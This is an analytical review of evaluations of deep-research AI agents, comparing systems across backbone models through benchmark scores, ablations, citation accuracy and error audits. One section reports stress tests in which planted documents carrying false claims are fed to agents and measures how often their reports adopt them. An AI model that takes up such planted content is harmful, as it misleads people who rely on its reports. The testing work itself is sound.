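In the 2,790 runs that Wang and colleagues labelled for TELBench, about 32% were clean, and 96% of those ended in a right answer. About 27% of the runs with errors also did, which brings the overall score to 49%. A new backbone could raise that score to 60% by increasing the share of clean runs from 32% to 48%, through better work or better checking. It could also reach the same benchmark score with just as many runs containing errors, if the share of those runs that ended in a right answer rose from 27% to 43%.

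### Leaderboards mix the design with the model

Zhao and colleagues used DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each report with an expert reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. A score of 50 means the two reports are equally good. Developers usually publish their system's score with the best backbone model they tried, so a high leaderboard rank may reflect a good design or just an expensive model.

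To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues reran three rival systems on Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. One was EnterpriseDR, the Salesforce system that also appears in DeepHalluBench. The table also shows VeriTrace's scores on its best backbone and on Qwen3.5-27B.

| System | Original backbone | Score there | Score on Qwen3.5-27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Researcher | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.94 | 48.03 | −5.91 |
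| EnterpriseDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.62 | 49.16 | −1.46 |
| WebWeaver | Qwen3-235B | 50.62 | 50.77 | +0.15 |
| VeriTrace | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 55.77 | 52.60 | −3.17 |

FS-Researcher led the three rivals on the published scores but came last on the shared model, so someone using the leaderboard to choose a design for a small model would have picked the wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues take the score drops in FS-Researcher and EnterpriseDR as a sign that larger models had been compensating for missing loops. The table doesn't support this very well. VeriTrace has all the loops, yet its score fell more than EnterpriseDR's with the move to the smaller model, so a drop can't show that a system lacks regulation. Testing the claim would require running VeriTrace and FS-Researcher on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B to see whether FS-Researcher lost more, but VeriTrace has no score on Claude.

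WebWeaver also fits the claim poorly. According to Zhao and colleagues, it keeps no record of how far it has resolved each concept, and it leaves any restructuring to the model's implicit reasoning. If the claim were right, its score should have fallen on a smaller backbone, but it didn't. One possible reason is that the new backbone wasn't weaker. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, whereas Qwen3.5-27B uses all 27 billion and belongs to a later generation. "Larger" can mean more total parameters, more computation per token or a newer model, and these don't always go together.

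FS-Researcher's drop of almost six points may also have other causes. Its Context Builder does explicitly check the notes against a checklist after each session, though Zhao and colleagues consider the checklist too static to count as one of their loops. But its agents also have to maintain folders, a to-do list and a log, which a smaller model may handle badly, and its developers may have written the prompts with models like Claude in mind. FS-Researcher and EnterpriseDR each ran only once on the shared model, but judging by the other systems, a drop of almost six points is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

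### How much the design adds on the same model

The comparison on Qwen3.5-27B is better evidence for a narrower claim, that VeriTrace's design helps when the underlying model is fixed. Zhao and colleagues ran VeriTrace and WebWeaver three times each. VeriTrace averaged 52.60 (standard deviation 0.31) and WebWeaver averaged 50.77 (standard deviation 0.34), so the 1.83-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

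Most of the advantage came from insight, where VeriTrace scored 56.12 and WebWeaver 51.30. WebWeaver was slightly ahead on comprehensiveness. VeriTrace also did better on DeepConsult's 102 business questions, beating OpenAI's reference report 81.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for WebWeaver. Four PhD annotators compared the two systems' reports blind on 20 questions, and all four preferred VeriTrace overall, again most clearly for insight. The same Qwen model wrote both sets of reports, so these preferences don't come from a better writing model.

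VeriTrace's score still depends on its backbone model. It scored 51.96 with a Qwen model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, 52.60 with Qwen3.5-27B, 53.50 with a set of larger Qwen models and 55.77 with DeepSeek-V4 Pro. This 3.81-point range is about twice VeriTrace's lead over WebWeaver. For insight, the range across backbones is 4.34 points, slightly smaller than VeriTrace's lead of 4.82.

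Some of the gain from DeepSeek may come only from how it writes the final report. When Zhao and colleagues changed the backbone, they changed both the model that plans the research and the one that writes the report. A model that writes better could produce a better report from the same notes, even with the same mistakes in them. They could have tested this by having DeepSeek write a report from the 27B version's notes.

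Systems with the same backbone can still do different amounts of work. On Qwen3.5-27B, VeriTrace makes about 212 model calls and 47 searches per question, and costs $0.63. Another system with the same budget for extra searches or redrafting might close part of the gap with VeriTrace. Cost also matters to someone choosing a system, since the DeepSeek version of VeriTrace scores 3.17 points higher but costs $1.96 per question, about three times as much.

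### Removing the loops one at a time

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of VeriTrace on the 27B backbone. Without deviation feedback, the planner no longer received quality scores or the table of search strategies. Without interpretive update, the software added each searcher's answer to the notes unchanged, without comparing it with earlier findings. To remove schema revision, they blocked the operations that concretise, rotate and correct the plan, but the agent could still add or prune a concept. In a fourth version, they replaced the graph with a flat list of topics, which also ruled out those three operations because they need edges.

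| Part removed | Change in score | Searches, relative to full system | Questions finished within 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation feedback | −1.96 | 1.22 | 86 of 100 |
| Schema revision | −1.36 | 0.98 | 96 of 100 |
| Interpretive update | −1.83 | 0.41 | 99 of 99 |
| Graph structure | −1.20 | 1.14 | 99 of 99 |
| All four | −2.81 | 0.54 | 100 of 100 |

The search counts help explain the losses. An agent without deviation feedback searched 22% more and produced worse reports. It could detect that something was missing, but not whether it needed a better source, an open one or a different question, so it kept running similar searches until time ran out. The true loss may be greater than 1.96 points, because the average leaves out the 14 unfinished questions, which were probably among the harder ones.

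Removing interpretive update had the opposite effect on searching. The notes no longer recorded which criteria were still unmet, so the planner treated a full store as a sign that the research was complete and ran 59% fewer searches. The 1.83-point loss may have come from this drop in searching, from contradictions left unresolved because the agent no longer compared new findings with old ones, or both. Testing a version that had to run as many searches as the full system would show how much of the loss came from poor checking.

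The losses from removing each of the four parts separately add up to 6.35 points, but removing all four together led to a loss of only 2.81. The parts overlap (a flat list already rules out most schema revision), and an agent that stops early has no time to get stuck in repeated searches. The individual losses therefore don't measure each part's share of the total.

With the loops and the graph removed, VeriTrace scored 49.80, below WebWeaver's 50.77. Its insight score fell by 4.35 points, nearly all of its lead on that measure. The search tools and writing steps were still in place, so the loops and the graph must account for the lead on this backbone. However, an agent with parts removed isn't quite the same as one designed to work without them, and WebWeaver is a fairer example of the second kind. Compared with WebWeaver, the loops add roughly 1.8 points.

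### When a graph does worse than a list

The VeriTrace paper's best evidence that a larger model can make up for missing checks is in an appendix, where Zhao and colleagues repeated two of these tests on a larger backbone. They first sorted the 100 questions by how many of the full system's three runs on Qwen3.5-27B had used the concretise, rotate or correct operation. The count was at least two runs for 11 questions, one run for 15, and none for the other 74. The first 11 are the questions where the agent's initial plan tended to go wrong.

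On those questions, the graph without full schema revision lost 4.61 points, while the flat list lost 2.98. This is surprising, since the graph holds everything the list does plus the links between topics. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to those links. A small model misjudges how some concepts depend on one another, and in a graph, unlike a list, each mistake affects everything downstream. With all its repairs in place, the graph does better than the list, so in their account schema revision makes a graph safe for a small model to use.

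The larger backbone consisted mainly of Qwen3.5-Plus, with 397 billion parameters. On it the difference almost vanished.

| Questions | Version | Change on Qwen3.5-27B | Change on larger Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan restructured in at least two of three runs | Graph without full revision | −4.61 | −1.43 |
| | Flat list | −2.98 | −1.36 |
| Plan restructured in one of three runs | Graph without full revision | −1.52 | −0.70 |
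| | Flat list | −0.64 | −1.36 |

The gap between graph and list on the hardest group shrank from 1.63 points to 0.08 (Zhao and colleagues calculated it before rounding). But the more telling comparison is between the two columns. If a larger model can stand in for a check, removing the check should hurt it less:

loss on small model − loss on large model = 4.61 − 1.43 = 3.18 points.

On these questions, the larger model made up for about 69% of what schema revision had contributed. The same subtraction gives 0.82 points for the 15 questions in the middle group. The pattern does not hold when the graph is removed, because the larger model lost less than the small one on the first group of questions but more on the second.

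These figures rest on very few questions. The graph's loss of 4.61 is an average over nine questions, because two of the 11 didn't finish without schema revision, while the list's loss of 2.98 is an average over all 11. If the list lost nothing on the two extra questions, its average over the other nine would be 3.64, and the gap would be 0.97 instead of 1.63. The significance tests show that each loss probably differs from zero, but they don't compare the two losses. The full system with the larger model also ran only once.

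The explanation that errors spread is plausible but untested, because nobody traced a false finding along the graph's edges. Restructuring also often fixes a clumsy plan, even when the plan contains nothing false. In the run on how wealthy governments invest, the full system halved its planned searches by regrouping them around four investors, while the version without schema revision worked through the original eight until its budget ran out. Wasted effort like this could account for much of the 4.61 points. The flat list also ran somewhat more searches than the unrevised graph, which may have helped it.

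A larger model may also have needed fewer repairs. Zhao and colleagues chose the questions based on the small model's runs. A larger planner that organised the research sensibly from the start would lose little without schema revision, because it would have avoided the error rather than corrected it. On the larger model, they reran only the versions without schema revision and without the graph. They did not test the loops that look for weak sources and contradictions, which are the ones most directly concerned with unreliable information.

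Two other systems allow a similar comparison, and they suggest that how far a better model can replace a check depends a good deal on the check. DeepRewind raised recall on DRBench by about as many points with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-4o, which suggests that the stronger model wasn't already doing what DeepRewind does. Relative to the starting score, however, the gain fell from 21% with GPT-4o to 10% with GPT-5.4. DS-MCM, the uncertainty monitor, helped the weakest of its three backbone models more than twice as much as either of the others.

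### What a report score leaves out

VeriTrace's main results are all ratings of report quality, and none of them counts the false findings in the notes. Such ratings may have little to do with reliability. In the published DeepResearch Bench results, three systems have almost identical overall scores but very different citation accuracy, which is the percentage of citations that support the claim attached to them.

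| System and backbone | Overall score | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research, GPT-5 | 50.60 | 34.74 |
| EnterpriseDR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.62 | 72.50 |
| WebWeaver, Qwen3-235B | 50.62 | 78.25 |

Open Deep Research's low figure may be partly due to GPT-5's tendency to group citations at the end of a paragraph, which FS-Researcher also reports. Even so, a report can evidently score as well when most of its citations don't support its claims as when most of them do.

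VeriTrace's citation accuracy was 68.46% on Qwen3.5-27B and 73.28% on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, below the roughly 78% that Google's and WebWeaver's systems both reached. Each citation was more likely to be supported on DeepSeek, but the average report also contained more unsupported ones. The number of supported citations per report rose from 134 to 236. Dividing by the accuracy gives totals of roughly 196 citations on Qwen and 322 on DeepSeek, so the number of unsupported citations rose from about 62 to about 86.

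Insight, where VeriTrace did best, is especially easy to score well on with a false premise. For example, "The market has passed a tipping point and will soon run short of installers" sounds more perceptive than "sales grew by 25%", so a judge that doesn't check the sales figure may well score it higher, even if the figure is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues claim that missing loops account for part of the apparent need for large models, not that the loops replace scale. They also argue that the loops keep the agent's notes consistent with the facts, but their experiments don't measure that.

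### Whether stronger models resist false claims

The planted-document tests come closer to separating substitution from masking, because every model receives the same false claim and the score measures only whether the report adopts it. Zhu and colleagues ranked their three backbone models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. If stronger models supplied the missing checks, FCAR should fall as the index rises.

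| Backbone | Index | WebThinker FCAR | DeerFlow FCAR | WebThinker adoption after retrieval | DeerFlow adoption after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 22 | 55% | 76% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34 | 50% | 60% | 51.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44 | 60% | 65% | 65.2% | 67.7% |

FCAR didn't fall steadily as models got stronger. Qwen3.5-397B, in the middle of the ranking, adopted the fewest false conclusions in both frameworks, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the strongest model, had the highest FCAR in WebThinker. The last two columns are better for comparing judgement because they leave out runs that never retrieved a planted document. In those columns, the weakest model was the most easily misled, by 11 to 25 percentage points, which gives a little support to the idea that larger models make up for missing checks. But the strongest model still adopted the false conclusion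 in about two thirds of the runs where it retrieved a planted document.

Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also wrote the planted documents, and a model may be more likely to accept claims written in its own style. If so, the test was harder for DeepSeek than for the other two models.

The gap in FCAR between the frameworks narrowed as the models got stronger, from 21 points with Intern-S1-Pro to 10 with Qwen and 5 with DeepSeek. The individual figures don't fit the idea that better models make the design matter less. Between the weakest model and the strongest, DeerFlow's FCAR fell by 11 points, but WebThinker's rose by 5, so about a third of the narrowing came from the better design getting worse. WebThinker had also done well with Intern-S1-Pro mostly by failing to retrieve the documents rather than by checking them.

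Rousseau and colleagues found much larger differences between models in their DeepStress tests. When every page was false, Search-R1 gave confident wrong answers about eleven times as often as GPT-5-mini at high effort. This is strong evidence that some models are cautious without an explicit procedure. Size may not be the reason, though, because GPT-5-mini gave confident wrong answers about three times as often at low effort as at high effort. It also avoided wrong answers more by declining to answer than by finding the truth, so a system that must always deliver a report might benefit less.

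Explicit checks also seem to need a capable model. With the defences that Zhu and colleagues tested on DeerFlow, the weakest model, Intern-S1-Pro, still adopted the false conclusion in more than half its reports, while one of the stronger models came down to 15%. In this test, a better model and better checks worked together more than they replaced each other. If checks simply replaced missing judgement, the weakest model should have gained the most. An instruction to use independent sources, for example, only helps a model that can recognise when two sources aren't independent.

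### Errors inside the runs

The most direct test of masking would be to count errors in recorded runs on weak and strong backbones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* reports a similar experiment, which replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, kept everything else the same, and ran 20 questions. The last third of the run accounted for 43.4% of propagation with GPT-4o and 42.7% with GPT-5. The first third accounted for 38.9% of the agent's use of retrieved material with GPT-4o and 39.4% with GPT-5. The agent left more relevant material unused when the results were more varied, and this correlation also stayed about the same, at 0.515 with GPT-4o and 0.496 with GPT-5.

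The designers conclude that these patterns come from the workflow rather than from a particular model. That may be right, but the figures show where errors occur, not how many there are. GPT-5 could have cut propagated errors from 100, with 43 of them late, to 20, with about nine of them late, and the first percentage would barely have changed. The experiment is therefore as consistent with a large fall in errors as it is with masking. Reporting the total error rate for both models would have settled the question for this agent.

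Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence that good results can hide bad research, since more than a third of their successful runs contained a harmful error. The agents ran on some of the best models of 2025, so capable models clearly don't eliminate these errors. To show that stronger models mask more errors, one would also need evidence that flawed runs succeed more often with stronger models.

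The kind of error did change between backbones. First errors in GPT-5's runs were more often unsupported claims and misused sources, while Gemini's were more often misread conditions in the question, and Claude's were more evenly divided between the two. A check that works well for one backbone may therefore target the wrong kind of error after an upgrade, even if the new model makes fewer errors overall.

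The same researchers tested how much an auditing procedure can add to a strong model's own judgement. The table gives each auditor model's overall F1 with a plain prompt and with DRIFT.

| Auditor model | Plain prompt | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 |

Every model did better with DRIFT than the best model did without it. Claude went from last place to first, so its low score with a plain prompt didn't mean it was unable to judge the claims. If models of this quality miss most errors when explicitly asked to find them, they are unlikely to catch the same errors unprompted while doing the research. However, an agent can still look things up during a run, so it might come across a correction that isn't in the record an auditor reads afterward.

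These four papers don't test the frontier models of late 2026, and Zhao and colleagues list their use of non-frontier backbones as a limitation. Better models may well have changed some results. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, weighed repeated reports almost perfectly when Shao and colleagues told them how strongly the reports' mistakes were correlated.
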